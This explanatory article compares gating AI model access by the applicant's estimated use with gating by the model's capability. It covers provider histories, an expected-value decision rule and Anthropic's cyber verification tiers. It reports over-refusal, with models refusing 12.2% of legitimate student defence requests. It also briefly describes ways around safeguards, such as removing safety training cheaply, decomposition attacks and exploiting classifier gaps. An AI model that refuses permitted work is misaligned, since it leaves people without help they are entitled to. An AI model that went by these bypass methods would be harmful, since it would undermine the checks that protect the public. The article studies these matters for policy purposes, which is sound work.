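# Deciding access to AI models by estimated use instead of by capability

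## What an access decision is and what it can rest on

Access to an AI model means the ways a person or organisation can use, inspect or change it. The model's provider, the company that trains it and offers it to others, decides who gets which kind of access. The provider can base that decision on what the model can do or on what a particular applicant will probably do with it. It can also publish the model for anyone to download, without choosing among users. The choice between these approaches hardly matters for most everyday work, such as summarising a report, because users don't need vetting for it. It does matter for abilities that help attackers about as much as defenders, such as finding flaws in software.

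### What a provider controls

A large model is a file of numbers, called weights, plus the code that runs them. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, so the provider's biggest decision is whether to let the weights leave its servers. If the weights stay there, customers send requests over the internet through a chat page or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another) and get back only the answers.

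A provider that keeps a model's weights private still has many choices about access. In *Position Paper*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) break an access decision into which parts of a model to share, what people may do with them, and which groups may do it. A provider might let the public query a model, let paying companies fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples), and let a government safety institute examine its internal workings.

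*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes ways to enforce such a decision. In software, the provider can train the model to refuse certain requests, or add a safeguard classifier, a separate AI system that detects risky requests and blocks or reroutes them. The provider can also use procedural controls, such as vetting applicants, requiring logins, capping the number of requests, monitoring traffic and banning users who break the rules. For example, a developer that does not want its language model diagnosing patients could strip medical text from the training data, but this would make the model worse at medicine for everybody. It could instead turn away customers who want the model for diagnosis. Much of the appeal of deciding by use is that other customers would keep the model's full medical ability.

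A provider can restrict or withdraw access to a model it hosts by closing an account, tightening a classifier or retiring the model. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a mild case, in which OpenAI told vetted security researchers that from September 2026 their accounts would return to the standard level of access unless they adopted hardware login keys. Revoking access does not recover earlier output, so a customer keeps any attack code the model has already written.

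A provider that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly all of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, describes such releases as irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies, and notes that users can more easily remove the safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, one of Meta's open models, for under $200 of computing.

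### Dual use

A capability is dual use when it serves both protective and harmful ends. In cybersecurity the usual case is the search for vulnerabilities, flaws through which an attacker can get into a system. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example. The sender may want to patch the flaws or to break in through them, and the words are identical either way. (The code may not be the sender's, either.)

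Biology has had the same problem for longer. Some laboratories print DNA to order. Researchers need this service for ordinary work, but in theory someone could use it to help make a biological weapon, so the laboratories have to screen orders, as Shevlane notes. DNA printers are also becoming more common, which has led to calls for manufacturers to build locks into the hardware.

Shevlane adds that AI is also dual use because a model built purely for benign ends can become harmful once somebody modifies it. A provider concerned about use must therefore consider modification too, which is much harder to control once others have the weights.

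### Three rules and three applicants

Suppose a provider has a model that can find flaws in software and write exploits, meaning working code that breaks in through a flaw. A hospital wants to use it to check the systems that hold its patient records. A security firm wants to use it to attack its clients' networks, with their permission, and find flaws before criminals do. Someone with a free email address and no stated employer also wants it, for unknown reasons.

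Under **capability-based gating**, the provider sets restrictions based on what the model can do, regardless of who is asking. If tests show that the model can write working exploits, the provider adds a classifier to block exploit requests from everyone, or withholds the model if the results look bad enough. All three applicants can get an ordinary code review, but all three are blocked when they ask for an exploit. The security firm loses most because its work requires exploits. Because there is no application, nobody can gain access by lying on one, but people can still try to trick the classifier.

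Under **use-based gating**, the provider grants or refuses access according to what it expects the applicant to do with the model. This estimated use case is a best guess based on the organisation, the task and any stated purpose. The hospital almost certainly wants to defend itself, so it gets a permissive version of the model, with some safeguards lifted or with training that makes it refuse less. That version might analyse attacks and confirm flaws. The security firm gets a more permissive version that also writes exploits, provided the firm can show that it is real and that its work is authorised. The stranger gets the ordinary version with the safeguards on.

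The provider can base that last decision on little except the misuse rate of people who apply in the same way, meaning the share who would use the model to do harm. The decision is not a judgment of the stranger personally, who may well be a student or the unpaid maintainer of widely used software. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sorts applicants in roughly this way, and a stranger can apply for its lowest tier by showing a government photo ID.

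Under **open release**, the provider publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and change the model without requesting access. The hospital benefits because it can run the model on its own machines and keep patient data in the building. The firm and the stranger can both remove refusals that get in their way.

Not everyone who can download an open model can afford the hardware to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates release (whether a model is available) from access (whether a given person can use it in practice). It estimates that running Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B locally takes at least eight specialist chips, which cost $200,000 or more upfront, not counting servers. The hospital might be able to pay that, but the stranger would have to rent computing or use a smaller model.

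Nobody can take back published weights, so a provider considering open release has to first judge the marginal risk, which is the harm that access adds beyond what people could do with tools they already have. Releasing a model that writes exploits adds little risk if an equally good one is already on the internet, but otherwise it gives strangers a new capability.

A company can use more than one access rule. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* groups Anthropic and OpenAI with closed frontier models, and NVIDIA, Meta and Hugging Face (which hosts models for download) with open ones, but OpenAI has also published model weights. Anthropic puts cyber safeguards on its models and relaxes them for applicants whose security work it has reviewed, but it forbids extortion and denial-of-service attacks for everyone, including approved applicants.

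### Stated purpose, estimated use and actual use

The word "use" can mean the purpose an applicant states, the use the provider infers, or what people actually do with the model, and these differ in practice.

A stated purpose takes almost no effort to write, and a competent fraudster will write the same one as a hospital administrator. It is informative only when the provider can check it against something hard to fake, such as a business registration or a record of past work. The estimated use case is the result of that check, and it can be wrong even when the applicant is honest, because an employee may have private plans or a thief may get hold of the account. The provider can observe actual use only afterwards, through its logs if it hosts the model, and perhaps not at all if it doesn't.

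Some early evidence suggests that actual misuse can differ widely from what a developer expects. OpenAI had prepared mainly for misleading political content from GPT-3, its main language model from 2020, and malware from Codex, a related model for writing code. By March 2022, according to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), it had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of outputs because it thought propagandists would need long articles, but a pilot study found that such limits had little effect on policy violations.

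These are only the cases OpenAI caught, and they concern misuse in general, so they aren't direct evidence of how well a provider can judge one applicant. But they suggest that a provider's expectations about misuse, which have to inform any such judgement, can be wrong in its first years with a new kind of model.

### A short history, 2020 to 2026

OpenAI tried a form of use-based gating with its first commercial product, an API to GPT-3 that launched in June 2020 as a private beta for approved customers and use cases. OpenAI cited revenue, the cost of running such large models, and safety as its reasons for not publishing the model. Since downstream uses were hard to predict, it wanted to be able to adjust access if harmful applications appeared. That unpredictability is a reasonable argument for keeping the weights private, but it also makes reviewing uses in advance harder.

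Before an application built on the API could go live, it had to pass a production review. Reviewers asked whether OpenAI supported the use, how open-ended and risky the application was, how the developer planned to handle misuse, and who the end users would be. Most of these questions were about the product rather than the developer. Open-endedness mattered a lot. By Shevlane's account, OpenAI treated extracting keywords from a passage as generally safe, banned spam, and judged tools for social media posts case by case. A chatbot that answered only mathematics questions would probably pass, but OpenAI was keen to prevent chatbots that would talk about anything. According to the review form, developers could typically expect an answer within two business days, which could be an approval, a request for more information or, as OpenAI put it, "in some cases a turndown".

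The company then gradually loosened the system. By March 2021 developers were running more than 300 applications on GPT-3, VentureBeat reported. That November OpenAI (2021) ended the waiting list, crediting better safeguards, but still reviewed applications before launch. According to a changelog entry of October 2022, which a developer copied into the forum thread *New Open AI App Review Process*, developers no longer had to wait for approval if they complied with the policies. In March 2023 OpenAI dropped the pre-launch review.

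In TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*, a spokesperson gave two reasons for the change: reviewers had approved "the overwhelming majority" of applications, and the company had become much better at monitoring. It would now look for problematic applications by monitoring their traffic, then investigate them. The argument has some force, because a queue that almost everyone passes makes many applicants wait for the sake of a few refusals. But a high approval rate could mean that few applicants had bad intentions, that reviewers could not spot the ones who did, or that the form put such people off applying. OpenAI had commercial reasons too. TechCrunch pointed out that an automated system would let it approve customers in higher volume, at a time when it was under pressure to turn a profit.

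Shevlane described the GPT-3 review, while it was still running, as an early example of "structured access." The provider controls how users interact with the system, both to limit harmful uses and to stop users from escaping those limits by modifying or copying it. The idea is that a model is both information and a tool, and that a provider can let people use the tool without giving them the information.

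Shevlane argues that partial secrecy does not work as a substitute. Microsoft researchers who were worried about offensive output published the chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with it unless they found replacement code online, and then they could use it for anything. Withholding the code could not limit them to good uses. Shevlane also warns that a developer who shares a model's details with a select group has no guarantee that the group will keep them secret.

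In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models in four sizes, for research under a noncommercial licence. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) promised case-by-case access to academics, people in government and civil society, and industry laboratories. This was also use-based gating, with affiliation as a proxy for intended use, but approved applicants received the weights themselves. Within days the full model was on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* traced its spread to a link on the message board 4chan. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary model.

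This is called diversion, which means that access passes from an approved user or use to an unapproved one. Even if Meta judged nearly every applicant correctly, one leaked copy was enough to give unapproved people access. As a hypothetical example, if 300 people receive the weights and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

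A Meta spokesperson defended the company's approach to CyberScoop, saying it balanced responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought the model had ended up "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious actor who looked for it. In a June letter (U.S. Senate, 2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, what criteria it had used, and whether it had considered offering access through an API instead. They granted that open models help research and competition, but argued that a company can update and control a centralised model more effectively when abuse appears.

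Checks on applicants returned gradually. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI announced identity verification with government-issued documents in April 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI began a pilot that gives vetted security professionals more capable or more permissive models. Two months later Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes plans, as of August, to expand the company's own verification programme, which checks applicants and grants them a permissive version. These schemes borrow from banks' "know your customer" (KYC) checks on a client's identity and business.

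OpenAI's reason for the change is slightly at odds with its reason for dropping review in 2023, when monitoring seemed good enough to replace the form. OpenAI still ran automated monitors in 2026, but it conceded that in cyber work it can be hard to tell from an action whether the person means to defend or attack, and that restrictions had hindered people acting in good faith. It therefore resumed asking users who they were.

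## The case for deciding by estimated use

The argument behind OpenAI's return to identity checks in 2026 applies well beyond cybersecurity. The same answer can help one person do honest work and another do harm, so a provider that ignores who is asking must either refuse both or answer both. Supporters of use-based gating think the provider should find out about the user instead of judging by the text of the request alone.

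### One question, two askers

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs the answer, but so does someone who wants to alter a virus to evade the immune system. A provider can err by blocking a legitimate user (over-refusal) or by letting a harmful request through (under-refusal). If its filter reads only the text, making the filter stricter reduces under-refusals but increases over-refusals.

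Under-refusals are more harmful than they appear because an attacker can combine the answers to many innocent questions. A model will probably refuse to explain how to modify a virus to avoid immune detection, but the attacker can split the project into ordinary questions and ask them separately. Researchers call this a decomposition attack. Training the model to resist trickery doesn't help much, because the provider is willing to let it answer each of these questions.

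There is decent evidence that AI models refuse legitimate cybersecurity requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 exchanges from an American competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of them. The rate ranged from 6.6% for Meta's Llama 3.3 to 19.5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with OpenAI's GPT-4o in between. Refusals were most common where the students most needed help. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. They also refused 30.5% of requests containing words like "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

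The models refused students more often when they said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned being on the defending team or taking part in a sanctioned event, and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers reworded the same requests to leave out these claims, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Students may have mentioned permission mainly when the request was sensitive anyway, but that can't explain the whole difference.

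These models date from 2024, and the study counted vague, generic advice as a refusal, which raises the figures. But Antipov (2026), in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (roughly, "Want to test an exploit? First prove to the AI that you're not a villain"), reports that filters in ChatGPT and Claude still hinder researchers who have the software owner's permission.

A model has good reason to distrust a claim of permission, since anyone can type one. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, warns that people sometimes make such claims to trick the model into doing harm. An honest defender can offer nothing better inside the chat, but use-based gating would provide a way to prove the claim outside it.

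Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, relaying the New York Times, describes a scientist who wanted help with a grant proposal for a project that would genetically modify the chikungunya virus to study, among other things, how it spreads and evades immunity. Such work can be legitimate, and even Anthropic's human investigators could not tell from the text whether this was. Anthropic blocked the researchers involved because they had also evaded its regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. It based the decision on what it knew about the users, but learned this only after they had been using the model.

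### Matching outputs to credentials

Wybitul's proposal is based on computer security, where a system checks a user's permissions before opening a file. The provider and outside experts would sort sensitive outputs into categories by subject and risk, and decide which credential each category requires. For each answer the model writes, the system would identify the answer's category and check whether the user holds the required credential.

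In Wybitul's sketch for pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone. Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, require an identity check. Details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certification, which the vaccine designer could show to get an answer. The categories would have to be finer than those in existing biosafety rules, which mostly cover whole organisms, because growing a dangerous pathogen takes several kinds of knowledge, such as how to obtain, cultivate and purify it. The experts would rate each piece of knowledge by how often people use it for harmless and harmful purposes.

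The credentials differ in how well they indicate likely use. An identity check costs less than $2 per user, by Wybitul's estimate, and mainly deters people and leaves a trail for investigators. *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026) similarly argues that passports and bank relationships make an identity harder to fabricate without making its owner any more trustworthy. A biosafety certification is better evidence of likely use, because an institution has already judged that the holder can handle dangerous material responsibly.

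The system has options between a full answer and a flat refusal. If it classifies an answer as restricted with high confidence, it can refuse and tell the user which credential would give access to it. If the classification is uncertain, it can write the answer but log the exchange and review the text before sending it.

Wybitul considers three ways to detect the category:

- The provider could train separate models and route each user to the right one. Unauthorised knowledge would then be physically absent from what the user can reach. Wybitul thinks that maintaining dozens of variants would be impractical, but a provider can manage a few. OpenAI, for instance, offers GPT-5.5-Cyber alongside the general GPT-5.5.
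- It could build one model with a separate module for each sensitive subject. An attacker who stopped the virology module from switching on, to avoid detection, would also lose the virology. This was only a theory in 2025.
- It could put a safeguard classifier over an ordinary model. This is the most practical option, but the classifier usually has to be smaller and quicker than the model it watches, and attackers can exploit the gap.

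*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) later extended the idea of a single model to published weights, which behave as a public model by default and unlock further abilities for anyone with a secret key. The researchers locked a new language, instruction-following and some made-up facts behind the key, and found no leakage into the public version. None of those abilities is dangerous, so we don't yet know whether the lock would hold against people with a strong reason to break it.

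The proposal is most persuasive on over-refusals. A provider could ask for credentials only where it would otherwise refuse. Legitimate users would lose nothing, because they could either accept the refusal, as they do now, or get verified. Wybitul adds that safety need not suffer, because the provider can make verification strict enough to deter "the overwhelming majority" of adversaries. That may not be enough, since a few malicious people would still get answers that were previously refused to everyone. How much this matters depends on the harm they could cause.

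Under-refusals are harder because the provider must ask for credentials for things that people can currently get without them. Wybitul estimates the effect of an extreme case, in which every question about pathogens requires verification. A keyword search of the topics in a million anonymised Claude conversations suggests that this would affect 0.85% of queries. For comparison, one of Anthropic's classifier systems wrongly refused about 0.5%. The share of queries is small, but biologists would meet the new barrier constantly, while most other users never would. The data also leave out laboratories that reach the model through the API, because they came only from the free and Pro tiers of Claude's chat service.

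Wybitul concedes other problems. Linking real identities to requests creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. Some countries don't issue the relevant certifications, so the system could shut out their researchers unless someone reviews their cases by hand. Some harmful projects may consist entirely of pieces that harmless work also needs, and sorting outputs won't separate those projects from the harmless work.

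### Which groups get which kind of access

Wybitul's scheme concerns answers from a hosted model, but a provider also has to decide who may fine-tune or download the model. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) proposes that companies lay these decisions out in a matrix. The rows are four groups of users: governments and their AI safety institutes, trusted auditors and partners, the research community, and the public. The columns are four styles of access: a chat page, an API for sending requests, an API for fine-tuning, and downloadable weights.

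Each of the 16 cells gets one of three ratings. The best means that there is strong evidence that this access would be safe and highly beneficial, the middle one calls for more research, and the worst means that the drawbacks might outweigh the benefits. A company might rate fine-tuning as safe for auditors, uncertain for researchers and too risky for the public. (This is an invented example, and Kembery and Reed's own ratings are hypothetical too.)

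Each group in this matrix serves as a rough estimate of how its members will use the model. Auditors will probably test it, and researchers will probably study it. The estimate is less reliable when a group's members differ, and "research community" covers both a first-year student and a professor of virology. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien, 2026) gives more detail for one row, outside evaluators. It defines three levels of access, from sending queries with minimal information about the model to inspecting its internals with comprehensive information.

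Kembery and Reed also want companies to commit in advance to the conditions under which they will grant or revoke each kind of access. One reason is financial, since a looser policy may bring in more paying customers even if it also helps malicious ones. They also worry that excessive caution can delay safety research, prevent good uses and concentrate power over AI in fewer hands.

So far the aim has been to let good users through a barrier. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is more ambitious. It wants developers to shape access so that cyber defenders gain an advantage over attackers, which it calls differential access. It sets out three approaches:

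- **Promote access**, for lower-risk capabilities. The developer opens the model widely and actively encourages defenders to adopt it.
- **Manage access**, for medium-risk capabilities. The developer controls distribution and gives some defenders priority.
- **Deny by default**, for the highest-risk capabilities. Only a select few defenders get in.

The developer should decide how strict to be based on the model's capability, and whom to give access based on the applicant's characteristics. The two most important characteristics are how securely and competently an organisation could use the model and how many other people depend on that organisation. A maker of a major operating system does well on both. A hospital or water utility is just as important to the people who rely on it, but may have hardly any security staff.

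In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) return to that last problem, a year after they helped write the IAPS report. By then Apple, CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation and a few other organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos model through a programme called Project Glasswing. Ee and Kraprayoon think that this kind of access gives defenders time to find and patch flaws before attackers have an equally good model, but that hospitals, utilities and ports may be unable to use that time without money, staff and tools built for them. Ee and Kraprayoon also list drawbacks of the delay. The wider public waits longer for a useful model, outsiders find it harder to check what the developer says about it, and organisations are sharply divided into those that have it and those that don't.

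### The decision rule

None of these schemes settles how sure a provider must be before it grants access. A simple expected-value calculation can at least show what that depends on. Let p be the misuse rate among people who apply in the same way. Let B be the benefit of giving access to one honest applicant, including the benefit to other people, and H the harm that one malicious applicant would do with the model. Some of that harm would happen anyway with other tools, so let c be the share that access adds. The marginal risk from one malicious applicant is then cH.

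If the provider admits somebody from this group, there is a probability of 1 − p that it produces the benefit B and a probability of p that it causes the added harm cH. Admission does more good than harm on average when

(1 − p) × B > p × cH

which rearranges to

**p < B / (B + cH)**

If the added harm is 1,000 times the benefit, the provider should grant access only if fewer than about 1 in 1,000 similar applicants are malicious. If the harm is a million times the benefit, the limit is about one in a million. Good open substitutes lower this ratio, which raises the limit, and this is a large part of the case for open release.

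Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, reach an equivalent test by asking when a restriction is worth having. They define a "Value Ratio" as the ratio of misuses to uses, multiplied by the ratio of the average harm of a misuse to the average value of a use. If the average harm is cH and the average value is B, the Value Ratio exceeds 1 exactly when p exceeds B/(B + cH). A ratio above 1 means that the misuses do more harm than the uses do good.

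Anthropic reasons similarly about single requests. In its constitution for Claude, it asks the model to imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and to choose the best policy for all of them. If they ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed, most are probably curious or careful, and the information is easy to find anyway, so c is small and Claude can answer. Other tasks may be so dangerous that Anthropic wants Claude to decline even if only one user in a million could do harm with them. Under the decision rule, that implies an added harm about a million times the benefit to an honest user. The constitution also allows Claude to help with some tasks even if most people asking have bad intentions, which requires the added harm to be smaller than the benefit.

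The rule also explains why Kembery and Reed's matrix needs two dimensions. The group of users affects p, and the style of access affects B and cH, because somebody with the weights can do more good and more harm than somebody with a chat page. B is also higher for the important defenders that IAPS emphasises, so a provider can reasonably accept a slightly higher misuse rate among organisations that protect millions of people than among hobbyists, provided those organisations would actually use the model.

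The formula gives a rough answer because a provider can only guess at B and H. They also have different units, since B might be counted in hospitals patched and H in blackouts. Both are averages, and a few extreme cases may account for most of the average harm. The rule also treats a small chance of catastrophe as equal to a certainty of proportionally smaller harm, which many people would reject when the harm is irreversible. It works best when the estimated benefits and harms differ by orders of magnitude, because an error of a factor of two or three then doesn't change the answer.

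### A worked example

Here is an invented case. A provider receives 100,000 applications for a permissive version of its model, and 100 of them come from people who would misuse it. It has a check that passes 95% of honest applicants and 5% of malicious ones. (Whether any real check is this good is a separate question.)

The check admits 94,905 of the 99,900 honest applicants and 5 of the 100 malicious ones. About 1 admitted user in 19,000 is malicious, compared with 1 applicant in 1,000. The check also turns away 4,995 honest people and 95 malicious ones, so 98% of those refused are honest. Use-based gating can therefore leave far fewer over-refusals than refusing everyone would, but it does not eliminate them.

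The table shows the total benefit minus the total added harm, in units of B, for three levels of harm.

| Added harm per malicious user | Admit all applicants | Admit those who pass | Admit nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times B | +98,900 | +94,855 | 0 |
| 1,000 times B | −100 | +89,905 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 times B | −99,900,100 | −4,905,095 | 0 |

When the added harm is 10 times the benefit B, the check does more damage than the misuse it prevents, and the provider should let everyone in. At 1,000 times B, admitting everyone roughly breaks even, while using the check produces a large gain. Use-based gating works best in this situation. With these numbers, it beats both alternatives whenever the added harm is between about 53 and 19,000 times B.

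The lower limit comes from the people the check refuses. Refusing them denies 4,995 honest people the benefit and prevents 95 misuses, so each misuse has to be at least 53 times as bad as a lost use. The upper limit is about 19,000 times, because the check admits about 19,000 honest users for each malicious one.

The result at 1,000 times B doesn't depend much on the starting misuse rate. Suppose news of the permissive version attracts criminals, and 1,000 of the 100,000 applicants are malicious instead of 100. The check then admits 50 of them, or about 1 in 1,900 admitted users, which is still within the limit of about 1 in 1,000. Without the check, 1 user in 100 would be malicious, about ten times the limit.

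### Where use-based gating becomes capability-based gating

If the harm from each malicious user is a million times B, the five who get through do far more harm than the 94,905 honest users do good. For the good to outweigh the harm while the provider still admits 95% of honest applicants, the check would have to let through only about 0.1% of malicious applicants, instead of the current 5%. With 100 malicious applicants, it would need about a nine in ten chance of stopping all of them.

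It could also make the check stricter for everyone, but that helps only if honest applicants pass much more often than malicious ones. With this pool and this level of harm, they must be about 1,000 times as likely to pass, but in the example they are only 19 times as likely. A check that admitted only 1% of honest applicants would have to admit fewer than 1 in 100,000 malicious ones.

If no check comes close to that, a provider following the decision rule will refuse practically everyone who applies, including the hospital, the security firm and the stranger, because of what the model can do. Use-based gating then becomes capability-based gating, so the two are less opposed than they seem. The provider will judge applicants when the possible harm is in a middle range and stop doing so when it is large enough.

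Anthropic already judges some requests by their estimated use. It doesn't want Claude to give real help towards mass-casualty weapons even to somebody who is probably doing vaccine research, because the risk of helping a malicious person by mistake is too high. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* applies the idea to whole models, and would grant access to the most capable systems according to legitimate need, organisational responsibility, safeguards and the consequences of misuse. But it also sets a ceiling above which nobody should build or deploy a system under any access rules.

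Exceptions are still possible below such a ceiling. The calculation above concerns a large pool of applicants whom the provider hardly knows. The provider may know a handful of organisations well enough to estimate a far lower misuse rate for them, and these may also be the ones that could do the most good. "Deny by default" in the IAPS scheme allows such exceptions. But mistakes in this small group would be very harmful, and its members would be obvious targets for anyone trying to steal access.

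### Combining organisation and task

The provider estimates p mainly from who the applicant is and what they want to do. The table below gives illustrative judgements for three applicants and three tasks. Image segmentation means dividing a picture into regions, for example to outline a tumour on a scan. Voice cloning means imitating a particular person's voice from recordings.

| | Image segmentation | Voice cloning | Exploit development |
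|---|---|---|---|
| **Hospital** | Reading scans. Grant. | Restoring speech to patients who have lost it. Grant with the patient's consent. | Unusual for a hospital. Ask who will do the work, and offer a defensive version meanwhile. |
| **Security firm** | Spotting fake login pages. Grant. | Testing whether a client's staff fall for a fake call. Grant with the client's written permission. | Core business. Grant with proof of authorised work. |
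| **Unknown individual** | Study or a hobby, most likely. Grant. | Could be an audiobook or a fraud. Limit to the applicant's own voice. | Could be a student or a criminal. Give the ordinary version. |

Who is asking matters a great deal for exploit development but makes almost no difference for image segmentation, where even a malicious user could do little harm. The ranking of applicants also changes with the task. The security firm has a better claim than the hospital to a model that writes exploits, even though the hospital may seem the most trustworthy of the three.

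So the provider can't score the organisation and the task separately and then multiply the scores. That works only if the two signals are independent, meaning that a request for exploits is equally strong evidence of malice whoever makes it. As an invented example of the error, suppose that malicious applicants in general are ten times as likely as honest ones to ask for exploits. Suppose also that 1 in 10,000 applicants from security firms is malicious, and 1 in 100,000 from hospitals. A provider that treats the signals as independent will multiply both rates by ten, giving 1 in 1,000 for a security firm that wants exploits and 1 in 10,000 for a hospital that does.

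But nearly everyone at a security firm asks for exploits, honest or not, so the request isn't evidence of malice and the rate should stay at 1 in 10,000. Honest hospital employees rarely ask for them. If only 1 in 1,000 does, while half of the malicious people applying from hospitals do (using a stolen account, for example), the request makes malice about 500 times as likely, and the hospital's rate rises to roughly 1 in 200. With an added harm of 1,000 times B, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. The provider that multiplied would hesitate over the firm's request, which is well within the limit, and approve the hospital's, which is five times over it.

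The signals are also linked because a competent impostor chooses them together. Somebody pretending to work at a hospital will describe a task that a hospital would plausibly have, so a consistent story is weaker evidence than it looks.

How much a provider can learn from the task also depends on the model. The provider of a single-purpose model knows roughly what any user will do with it. Anderljung and Hazell cite DeepNude, an application that removed the clothes from people in photographs. Nobody needs to investigate its applicants, since its ordinary use is harmful. A tumour-segmentation model, by contrast, is nearly always used for good.

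Even a single-purpose model can be put to a use its makers did not expect. MegaSyn designs molecules for new drugs and normally penalises those it predicts to be toxic. In 2021 two researchers reversed this by swapping a 1 and a 0 in the code. As Anderljung and Hazell recount, the modified system ran for a few hours on a 2015 MacBook and listed more than 40,000 toxins, some of which it predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. "Designing molecules" described the task accurately both before and after the change, but it did not show the aim of the work, which anybody able to edit the code could change.

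Requests for access to a general-purpose model are much harder to judge by the stated task. Somebody who gets access to summarise contracts can use the same account to write phishing emails the next day. This is why OpenAI's reviewers worried about open-ended applications in the GPT-3 years. Unless something holds the user to the approved task, the provider has to estimate the misuse rate across everything the model can do, and it must base that estimate mostly on the organisation requesting access.

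Wybitul's categories would restore some of the missing information. If each credential unlocks one kind of output, a general model works like a collection of narrower ones, and the security firm that is allowed to write exploits gets no help with virology. But the categories would not stop one of the firm's employees from using an exploit against a company that never hired the firm.

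## How providers estimate use today

Anthropic and OpenAI both run verification programmes for security work and have started to vet biologists. They can check an organisation's claims against registries, certificates and published work. They have much less evidence about the proposed task, because most of what they know about it comes from the applicant.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Most security work needs no verification. Customers can use the ordinary versions of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts. The Cyber Verification Program is for people whose legitimate work, such as confirming that an exploit works, keeps setting off the safeguard classifiers.

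Until October 2026 the programme had only one level of access. In an approval email that September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic told an applicant that it had adjusted the safeguards on the named accounts "to allow for the cyber use cases you described". The description could affect whether an applicant was approved, but not the level of access they received.

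On 6 October Anthropic replaced this with three tiers. The middle tier is named after red teams, groups that attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
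| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

The tier depends on the applicant's work, so an important applicant doesn't automatically get a high one. A company that runs a power grid will usually belong in Defense Access, because most of its security staff are trying to keep attackers out. To get Specialized Access, it would have to show that it is authorised to test power grid systems and list the activities it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government.

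Defense Access is fairly easy to get. An individual shows a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work. An organisation must also attest that its accounts use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password). It must attest too that it replaces its API keys (the passwords that programs use) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require logins that resist phishing and will stop accepting long-lived keys.

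For Red Team Access, Anthropic wants evidence that the applicant already does red-team work. A company with its own red team has to prove that it has a serious security programme, for example with a current security certificate or at least a year of running a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. It must name the team and its leader, give the team's rough size, and confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also needs either certified testers, public evidence of the team's work, or a redacted report from an internal test. Government red teams must meet nearly the same requirements but don't have to prove that they have a security programme.

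Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. But it can't look up everything on the list. The organisation itself attests to its security controls and confirms that tests are approved in advance.

Anthropic bans some work in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data or devices, physical damage, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. The ban on stated malicious intent will mostly miss people who hide theirs. Approval changes only the cyber safeguards, so a verified red team gets no extra help with biology. The classifiers also make mistakes, so they may still block the team's permitted work.

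By default, approval covers only internal use, meaning work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. Independent hunting for bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reported flaws, counts as internal too. An organisation that wants to use its access for customers needs a separate approval for each service or product:

- In a managed service, the organisation's staff use Claude, and the customer sees only finished work that the staff have reviewed.
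- In a constrained product, customers use a defensive tool built on Claude but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts these only for Defense Access.
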